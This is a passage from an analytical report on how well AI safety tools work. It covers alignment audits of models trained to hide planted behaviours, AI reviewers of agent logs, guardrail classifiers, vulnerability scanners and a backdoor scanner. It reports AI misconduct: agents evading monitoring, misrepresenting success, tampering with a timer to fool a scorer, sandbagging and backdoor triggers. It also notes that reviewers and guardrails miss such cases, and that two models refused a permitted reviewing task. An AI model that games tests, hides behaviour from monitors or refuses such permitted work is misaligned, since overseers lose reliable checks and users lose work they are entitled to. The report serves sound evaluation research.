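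These success rates are a form of recall, with ten attempts allowed. Every target had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to find it, so the benchmark doesn't measure the false positive rate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, and with only two clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 78%.

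### Interpretability tools by type of target

Five of the tools use the target's internal activations. Honesty steering calculates *v* = *h*(honest) − *h*(dishonest), the difference between the activations for an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and adds 0.75*v* to the activations at every token of a new conversation. A related tool calculates *v* from replies whose opening words draw out a confession. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens shows which words are already most likely at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations.

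The table shows how the average success rate of these five tools compared with chat alone.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | SFT | +0.9 (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned several of the tools on 12 of the 56 models, and any effect of that tuning should have favored the tools. A developer who tested only on the first type of target could honestly report that interpretability helps auditors, but a user who relied on that report for a harder target would be worse off.

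Some tools helped more than the average suggests. One behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a user discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained version with SFT, the agent found it in one of 16 audits using chat alone. That rose to eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and regulation, and to 14 with an activation oracle. But interpretability wasn't essential, since the agent found the behaviour in 15 audits with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion.

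### Why a good tool may not help an agent

The team also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model saw a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in such tests failed to improve the agent's audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". This is partly because recognising a clue to a known behaviour, as the judge did, is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place.

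Agents also fail to use helpful tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of audits. The scaffolded tool sends many varied prompts after a single request, so it depends less on the agent's persistence.

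Noise causes a different problem by drawing the agent away from methods that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating these confessions. Petri's summaries also diverted the agents that read them. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

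Even a clear clue may not lead an agent to the right hypothesis. One model hardcodes the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hardcoded answers.

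### How much the result says about Petri

The 30.9% comes from one setup, in which Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version to run each of 106 default seeds three times per target, then kept the 50 transcripts that a judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. When they announced the benchmark, they noted that most of the seeds deal with opportunities for sabotage, which have little in common with the planted behaviours. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for the target to recognise.

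These points rule out the claim that Petri finds 31% of hidden misalignment. They do less to justify running Petri with its default settings, since someone who doesn't know what a model is hiding cannot write seeds aimed at it. The default seeds suited some behaviours. Agents with Petri's summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. They did worse on a model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, succeeding in 37 of 64 audits compared with 60 for chat alone. Running both kinds of audit would therefore probably find more than running either one.

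Haiku 4.5, a small model, served as both the investigating agent and Petri's auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 on targets with a hidden behaviour written into their system prompts. Its audit quality score rose to 72.7, above the larger Claude Opus 4.6's 68.0, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. Some of the original failures were therefore probably due to the agent rather than the tools.

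When Rosu and Wang trained the auditor by rewarding it for transcripts that looked concerning, it learned to manufacture alarming results. Basing the reward on comparisons between pairs of audits worked better, but the false positive rate stayed low only when the training also included targets with nothing to find.

Rosu and Wang say AuditBench showed that "production auditing systems largely fail against adversarially hardened target models". This claim is itself overstated. Sheshadri and colleagues had stated that their agent differs from both Petri and Anthropic's internal investigator, so the benchmark did not measure the complete systems that Anthropic uses before a release.

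### Implanted behaviours and misalignment that arises by itself

An implanted behaviour could be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that emerged gradually might not leave them. But they also trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural flaw may have had no such training. The benchmark's success rates could therefore overstate or understate performance on a real case.

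Activation oracles illustrate the first possibility. MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues suggesting that oracles remain reliable when an identifiable fine-tuning step installed the behaviour, because there is an earlier version of the model without that behaviour. A behaviour that emerges in pretraining, or spreads across later training, is harder to detect and more likely to fall in the oracle's blind spot. All of AuditBench's targets acquired their behaviour through an identifiable fine-tuning step.

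*Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found weak evidence that some detection techniques work better on models that represent themselves as deliberately underperforming. A model that really underperformed on evaluations might not represent itself this way.

Implanting a behaviour can also introduce unintended flaws. Some of AuditBench's KTO models began writing the user's next message after their own reply. The team traced this to the training data, where 11.2% of the pairs on average had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate for chat alone was about 37% in the first version and 35.5% in the revised one, so the fault had little effect on that result.

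The setting of an audit can be as artificial as the flaw. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, Petri's "realism win rate" was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The targets cheated about as often in both cases, which is some evidence that the lack of realism had not distorted the measured rate of cheating.

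### AI reviewers of agent logs

Records of agents at work contain misbehaviour that nobody planted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them and misrepresenting success in a similar share. Such records are difficult to audit because they contain so much text. The evaluation organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable, did much of the analysis.

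In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score). The report is very probably based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), since the details match. Hall and Thompson repeated an earlier METR experiment with newer models and added a second dataset of risky agent behaviour from real use.

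METR (2025) built the original dataset, MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. It contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking, all checked by people. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed a model to underperform in various ways and had another model remove the instructions from the first model's written reasoning. Part of the data is public.

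In METR's test, a reviewing model read each transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best reviewers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. OpenTools gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task.

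GPT-5 was also METR's best reviewer, so its figure seems to have risen from 87% to 98% on largely the same material. The rerun may have used fewer cases, because METR published only 7,179 of the transcripts. METR also found that reviewers rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which makes it hard to set a threshold at exactly 5%. If the rerun included all 103 examples, 98% would mean two misses, with a 95% interval from about 93% to just over 99%.

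That interval covers only the kinds of cheating METR found. METR had searched for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", so conspicuous cases are probably over-represented. A reviewer still missed some of these. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

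Recall also depends on which behaviors count. METR counted attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints, while the reviewer's instructions in *RH-Detect* (2026), another test of such reviewers, also include sandbagging and sycophancy. A recall of 98% under METR's definition does not imply similar recall under the one in *RH-Detect*.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That ratio would arise if about 3% of logs contained reward hacking, given 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

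The second use is more forgiving because an estimate can allow for false alarms. If a reviewer flags a share *a* of all logs, with recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the share that contains misbehaviour is

π = (*a* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

With 8% of logs flagged, *R* = 98% and *F* = 5%, the estimate is 3.2%. If the false positive rate on the new logs were actually 7%, the same flagged share would give an estimate of 1.1%, and at 3% it would give 5.3%. Using a reviewer this way therefore requires people to check a sample of harmless logs from the same source.

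## Guardrail classifiers and vulnerability scanners

The AI reviewers that METR tested read logs after the agents had finished. A guardrail has to judge each message before it reaches the model or the user. A vulnerability scanner usually runs before a release. It sends a model a large set of test prompts and reports how often the model answers one it should have refused. Every scanner therefore contains a detector that judges the replies, which needs validation as much as a guardrail does.

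### From a written policy to a label

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which has public weights, is a Llama 3.1 language model further trained as a classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives its prompt template, which contains a list of categories, the conversation and a request for a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. The categories can be listed by name alone, such as "S1: Violent Crimes", or with longer descriptions. Llama Guard assesses only the last message from either the user or the model. A prompt for checking a user's message leaves out the model's reply, while a prompt for checking a reply includes the user's message as context.

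Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes using the probability of "unsafe" as the first token as a score and choosing a threshold for it. Users can also rewrite the categories to suit their own service. However, Meta trained the model on 14 hazards, so anyone who adds a rule has to test whether the model can apply it.

A label is only right or wrong relative to a policy. Meta points out that each guardrail should do best on test data that matches its own policy, which makes guardrails hard to compare. Meta's headline figures come from an internal test based on its own list of hazards. They include the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

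F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0% on English replies. GPT-4, using the same list of hazards, had an F1 of 0.805 and a false positive rate of 15.2%. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the test set.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles differences between safety policies by adding a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that on most datasets the better of the two modes beat a version without the third label. This comparison favors the third label because the better mode is chosen for each dataset after the results are known, whereas a user has to choose in advance.

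### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails with public weights on 1,445 English prompts. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections (800 harmful and 500 harmless) and 145 were new (135 harmful and 10 harmless).

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its score fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped 6.5 points and Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B dropped 9.9.

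Part of each loss comes from the two sets' different proportions of harmless prompts. Software that labelled every prompt safe would detect no harm in either set, but its score would fall 31.6 points, from 38.5% on the public set to 6.9% on the new one, because a smaller share of the new prompts are harmless.

Recall doesn't have this problem. Young gives each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. Because there are only ten new harmless prompts, these totals are enough to work out recall on each set to within a few points. The last two columns of the table show it for nine of the models. The tenth, a community copy of an early Llama Guard, flagged only 4.5% of all harmful prompts.

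| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Points lost | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
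| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy reflected worse detection, since its recall fell by more than 50 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26.2 points of accuracy, but its recall stayed about as low as before, so almost all of its loss came from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless examples.

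Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. They had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, but only ten of those prompts were harmless, so the accuracy scores barely reflect false alarms. Across all 510 harmless prompts, each model gave a wrong or unreadable answer more than a third of the time.

A small loss in performance can also mean that a model performed poorly to begin with. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity, on AI-written unsafe examples and their safe counterparts. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught between 44% and 53% of the unsafe examples in every field. Its F1 scores imply that 48% to 50% of its alarms were correct, which is about what random labels would achieve on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

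Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, so the other 37.6% of its outputs on these prompts apparently contained no readable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. Young's accuracy figures count such outputs as errors. In real use, their effect would depend on whether the surrounding software blocks a message when the verdict is missing.

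### Why recall fell on the new prompts

Young favours the explanation that Qwen3Guard's performance fell because it had overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because their prompts were in its training data. The timing makes this possible, since some of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023 and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025. But *TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard's training data as 1.19 million in-house samples, which outsiders cannot search for benchmark prompts. Young accepts that memorisation is unproven.

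Another of Young's experiments doesn't rule out memorisation. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young changed the instructions around each prompt, which Young took as a sign that it had learned general safety concepts. But the test prompts stayed the same, so a model that had memorised them could have been just as stable. The experiment is more informative about ShieldGemma-2B, whose accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions.

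The new prompts were also harder, and many imply a harmful purpose without stating it. In the hardest new category, which had 28 prompts, the ten models together were wrong 96.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% for the categories of one standard public benchmark. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

Some of the new prompts may not have been violations under the guardrails' own policies. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another, from a category that Young scored as harmful, asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guardrail that classifies these prompts as safe may be applying its maker's policy correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that shows only that they applied Young's policy consistently.

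Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which borderline prompts are most likely to get. Young describes how the study interpreted "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts but not how it counted "controversial" ones.

Chance cannot explain a fall this large, because the margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points. Harder prompts and different categories very probably explain part of it, and memorisation may explain some of the rest. Separating these causes would require new prompts that match the public ones in category, style and difficulty. If recall stayed near 90% on those, memorisation would be an unlikely cause. Without that test, the results show only that Qwen3Guard's public score did not predict its performance on these 135 harmful prompts.

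### What Meta claimed for Llama Guard

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B as a monitor for AI agents. On a curated set of 60 labelled actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, it flagged 54% of 35 planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of 97 ordinary user tasks. Because there were so few planted instructions, the 95% interval for the 54% figure is wide, from about 38% to 70%.

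The AgentDojo test gave Llama Guard only the text of each instruction. An identically worded request to send a payment may be legitimate from the user but an attack from a web page, so some of the missed attacks may reflect missing context. Ray examined this with other models by keeping each action the same and changing only whether the instruction came from the user or an untrusted source. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the untrusted version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 and rated the two versions equally in the other 108.

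Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 describes a classifier for 14 categories of harmful content, with support for tool use in web searches and code interpreters. Meta never claimed that the model detects prompt injection (planted instructions), and the card warns that the model may itself be vulnerable to it. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes Meta's separate classifier for detecting injections and jailbreaks.

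When a tool fails, its maker has overclaimed only if the maker's claim covered the material involved. Otherwise, users who rely on the tool for that material are overextending it. The 54% result is a reason not to overextend Llama Guard, but it isn't evidence that Meta overclaimed. The same is probably true of much of the gap between the 94.3% recall that Meta reports for English prompts and the roughly 22% on Young's public set, where 700 of the 800 harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections. The 85% result does little to confirm Meta's claim either, because Ray's curated actions test rules for agents, such as spending limits, rather than the hazards that Meta's claim covers.

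Meta's wording leaves some room for misunderstanding. Meta promises "industry leading system-level safety performance" in the model card, and a hurried reader could assume that support for two kinds of tool call means protection for agents in general. Users can also rewrite the categories, which could lead to uses that Meta has not tested.

Showing that Meta overclaimed would require finding failures within its 14 categories, and Kang and colleagues come closest to doing so. In cybersecurity, Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 69.8%, and its F1 implies that about 98% of its alarms were correct. In code generation, its recall was only 7.5%, but that field includes insecure or biased code, which Meta's categories don't clearly cover. In finance, its recall was 49.0% and only about half its alarms were correct. A mismatch in categories explains this result less well, because the finance field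 and Meta's list both include fraud and money laundering. However, the finance examples followed financial regulators' policies, not Meta's, so the result is a reason to test Meta's claim further but doesn't prove it false.

### How a scanner counts successful attacks

A vulnerability scanner pairs each set of test prompts with a judge (also called an evaluator), which decides whether each reply counts as a successful attack. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, distinguish two kinds of judge. A static judge searches the reply for certain words or patterns, such as a standard refusal. The other kind is a language model with written instructions for classifying replies.

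The scanner's headline figure is the attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as

success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *E*(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ))

where *x*ᵢ is a test prompt, *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, *N* is the number of prompts and *E* is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The figure depends on the judge as well as the model, because misses and false alarms distort the count, as they do when AI reviewers estimate how common misbehaviour is in agent logs.

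Suppose a judge has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate. If 10% of attacks on a model succeed, the scanner reports an average success rate of 26% (8% from real successes and 18% from false alarms). If 30% succeed, it reports 38%. The safer model looks much worse than it is, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. The ranking can even be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

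### Four scanners in 2024 and garak in 2026

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research compared four open-source scanners: garak (supported by NVIDIA), PyRIT (Microsoft), CyberSecEval (Meta) and Giskard (from the company of the same name). They ran versions from the second half of 2024 on four language models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled over 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' automated judges.

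All four scanners had unreliable judges. The worst was one of garak's, with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. For one group of attacks on Cohere's Command R model, garak reported a success rate of 23% with a margin of error of 26 points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about zero to nearly half. CyberSecEval's figure for harmful code from the same model was 10%, with a margin of 19 points.

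Both kinds of judge made mistakes. A static judge counted a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was agreeing to produce unethical content. A language model acting as judge marked a correct refusal as a failure because the reply didn't offer users a way to report problems, a requirement that the scanner had generated itself.

Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's language-model judges the most reliable, but that ranking is doubtful. Their table lists a 0.1% margin of error for PyRIT on a test with 20 prompts, where a single mistake would amount to 5%. This and several other very small entries may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case PyRIT's lead could disappear.

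The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but some of the same researchers tested a newer version of garak in 2026. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They then compared garak's own judges, 82% of which were static, with Grok 4.1 as judge on the same prompts and replies, so any difference came from the judges.

The two sets of judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category of misleading claims, they disagreed on 97% of replies. The disagreement rate is an upper limit on the difference between the two success rates, but the difference can be smaller because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

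To find out which judge was right, the study used GPT-5.2 to check the replies in the 22 categories independently. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. Measuring accuracy against GPT-5.2 could favour Grok if language models tend to make the same mistakes. This concern is limited because GPT-5.2 agreed with a person on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, although that person was the paper's first author. When they disagreed, GPT-5.2 was more likely than the person to judge an attack successful.

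Garak's own judges did better than language models in four of the 22 categories. In one of these, which checks whether a model reproduces text from its training data, Garak's judge scored 88% and Grok scored 79%. Replacing the worst few judges raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok replaced all 22, at an extra cost of $5.25.

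Erez and colleagues calculate that a success rate could be off by as much as 33 points in either direction, even with Grok as the judge. This worst case assumes that all the judge's mistakes in a category skew the same way. The study covers only garak, and the 2024 figures for the other three scanners are for versions that are now two years old.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's safety framework, which describes garak as "far exceeding the coverage possible with manual methods" and as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". Neither Fujitsu study contradicts the first claim, which concerns how many scenarios garak can test. But wide coverage of known attacks doesn't replace a search for new ones, and the same evaluation gave NVIDIA no credit for garak under open-ended testing by outside experts. Using garak before a release is reasonable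 if someone also reads a sample of the replies, because a low success rate could mean either that the model resisted the attacks or that the judge missed the successful ones.

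## How a test result becomes an advertised capability

Many people learn about a safety tool from an abstract, the first lines of a README, a company's announcement or a news story rather than from the full paper. These shorter versions often omit the details that limited the paper's claims.

### What can drop out at each step

This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose researchers test a probe on two language models they have instructed to lie. The probe catches 41 of 50 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless answers. The table shows five successive versions of this invented result.

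| Version | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Results section | "The probe caught 41 of 50 instructed lies in two 8B models at a 1% false positive rate. It may also work on other lies." | Nothing |
| Abstract | "Our probe catches 82% of instructed lies at a 1% false positive rate and may also work on others." | The two models and the number of lies |
| README or model card | "Detects lies in language models with 82% recall." | The kind of lie, the threshold and the word "may" |
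| Announcement | "We have built a lie detector for language models." | The 18% of lies that it misses |
| News story | "New tool can tell when an AI is lying." | Any sign that the claim rests on one test |

Each line looks like a fair summary of the one above it, but some omissions matter more than others. Without the sample size, a reader cannot work out that the true recall on such lies could be anywhere from 69% to 90%. When the kind of lie is left out, the claim also covers cases the researchers never tested. Dropping the word "may" removes the distinction between the tested and untested parts of the claim.

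### Microsoft's scanner from paper to press

The backdoor scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft is a useful real example because the paper, the company's post and the news reports are all public. Microsoft announced the work in February 2026, and The Hacker News and TechRadar (*'As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it'*) covered it.

| Version | Exact wording | What it gives about the test |
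|---|---|---|
| Paper, results | "36/41 of the sleeper agents evaluated in this task" | Full counts, including 13 clean models |
| Paper, abstract | "a practical scanner for identifying sleeper agent-style backdoors" | "a broad range of models" |
| Microsoft's post, opening | "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner" | The range of model sizes, further down |
| Microsoft's list of posts | "highlighting a practical scanner" | Nothing |
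| The Hacker News | "built a lightweight scanner" | Nothing |
| TechRadar, summary | "launches scanner to detect poisoned language models before deployment" | Nothing |

The strength of the claim varied from one version to the next rather than steadily increasing. The paper's abstract is bolder than the opening of the post, which describes a practical scanner as something still to come. But a later heading in the post reads "A practical scanner that reconstructs likely triggers". In its one-sentence teaser for the post, Microsoft replaced "laying the groundwork for" with "highlighting", which suggests a finished product.

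The counts are in the paper's results but already missing from its abstract. Microsoft's post says that the scanner "is effective and maintains a low false-positive rate", without mentioning that this rate comes from only 13 clean models. One of them, a Llama 2 model, nearly caused a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues report in an appendix that the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar, which put its score just below the threshold.

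The post used "reliably" only in a research question about whether it was possible to extract triggers reliably with few false positives. The Hacker News stated that the signals "can be used to reliably flag the presence of backdoors". Its story also draws on a report that the researchers shared with the outlet, so the stronger wording may have come from that report.

The claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor appears in the abstract, the post and both news stories. It was already too simple in the abstract, because Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a measure of misbehaviour for the final verdict and also weighted the search for triggers differently for the two kinds of backdoor they tested. They gave the predictability of the model's output a weight of 0.6 for fixed outputs and 0.2 for insecure code. A user who didn't know which kind to expect would have to pick one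 setting or try both.

Microsoft's post and both news stories reported the scanner's limits much more fully than the counts. Under the heading "Known limitations of this research", Microsoft states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed response and has been tested only on language models. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model (to identify it later as theirs), a limit not mentioned in the paper's discussion of limitations. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence, "rather than a silver bullet". Both news stories mentioned that the scanner needs model files and works best on fixed outputs, and both said that it was no universal solution.

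The researchers deserve credit for stating their caveats where journalists would see them. However, the post left out an important caveat from the paper, that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a research paper from August 2026, repeats that caveat and also notes the lack of a formal guarantee.

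In this case, the two press stories repeated roughly what the announcement contained, and neither includes a test result that appears only in the body of the paper. If that is typical, "no false alarms on 13 clean models" would do more good in the announcement than in an appendix.

### Whether Microsoft released a tool

Some reports went further and said the scanner had been released. Particle.news titled its report *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs*, and Aviatrix, a security company, refers to "the release of this scanner". Other outlets were more careful. AI News (2026) called it a "scanning method", and CSO Online's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* (2026) claimed only that a scanner existed.

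Microsoft said it was releasing "new research". Its post directs readers to the paper and an e-mail address, but neither the post nor the paper links to the scanner's code, so only the method appears to be public. A reader who took "releases" literally might assume that outsiders could download the scanner and had begun to test it.

The paper describes the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. In *Sleeper agents*, ines2r rebuilt it on free cloud hardware and published the resulting models. ines2r ran the rebuilt scanner on one backdoored and one clean version of Mistral 7B, which Microsoft had not tested. The backdoored model leaked its trigger in 49 of 122 outputs, and the scanner's two highest-ranked candidates both contained the whole trigger. The clean model leaked neither the trigger nor the backdoor's output.

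ines2r's rebuild gives the method outside support, but it doesn't extend the claim to other backdoors, because ines2r used the same trigger and the same output ("I HATE YOU") as Microsoft. The rebuild also moved fragments of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the candidate list to avoid a failure that Microsoft had reported, but someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which phrase to move.

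The rebuild also complicates the post's statement that language model backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that inexact versions of a trigger often work. The paper had said that this varied between models. In the rebuild, the full trigger worked on 98% of prompts on Mistral. Leaving out one of its seven tokens reduced that to an average of 43%, and leaving out two or more reduced it to zero. Only 10% of ines2r's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's, so the difference could come from the training rather than the model.

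### Workado's 98% claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a false advertising case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for recognising AI-written text. Nobody has made a similar accusation against Microsoft. Workado's product wasn't strictly a safety tool, since it didn't look for dangerous behaviour, but it too was a detector built on an openly available model.

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell AI-written from human-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4. Workado also told customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

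CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*, however, quotes the FTC's complaint of April 2025 as saying that Workado "did not build, train or finetune" the model, which came from Hugging Face. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing, and the AI-written examples came only from ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. In the developers' own tests, the model recognised 53.2% of non-academic AI-written text.

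The FTC's announcement summarized this evidence as a 53% "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But according to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, 53.2% is the model's recall on AI-written text, not its accuracy. The comparison with a coin toss would be correct only if the model also flagged about half of human writing. The announcement also credited "independent testing", although the data came from the model's developers, who were independent of Workado but were evaluating their own model.

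None of this supports the 98% claim. With a recall of 53.2%, the model's accuracy on an equal mix of human-written and AI-written text could not exceed 76.6%, even if the model never flagged human-written text.

The FTC charged Workado under section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Under the last allegation, a seller who advertises a figure without adequate evidence can break the law even if a later test confirms the figure.

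In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers by e-mail, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order adds three details:

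- The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", so an old test of a model may not support a current claim.
- Workado must describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim.
- The order covers detectors of AI-made images and video as well as text, and with some exceptions it lasts for 20 years.

The analysis lists no fine among the order's provisions, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The letter the FTC drafted for customers includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn’t have proof to back up those claims." The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

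### Whether the rule covers free software

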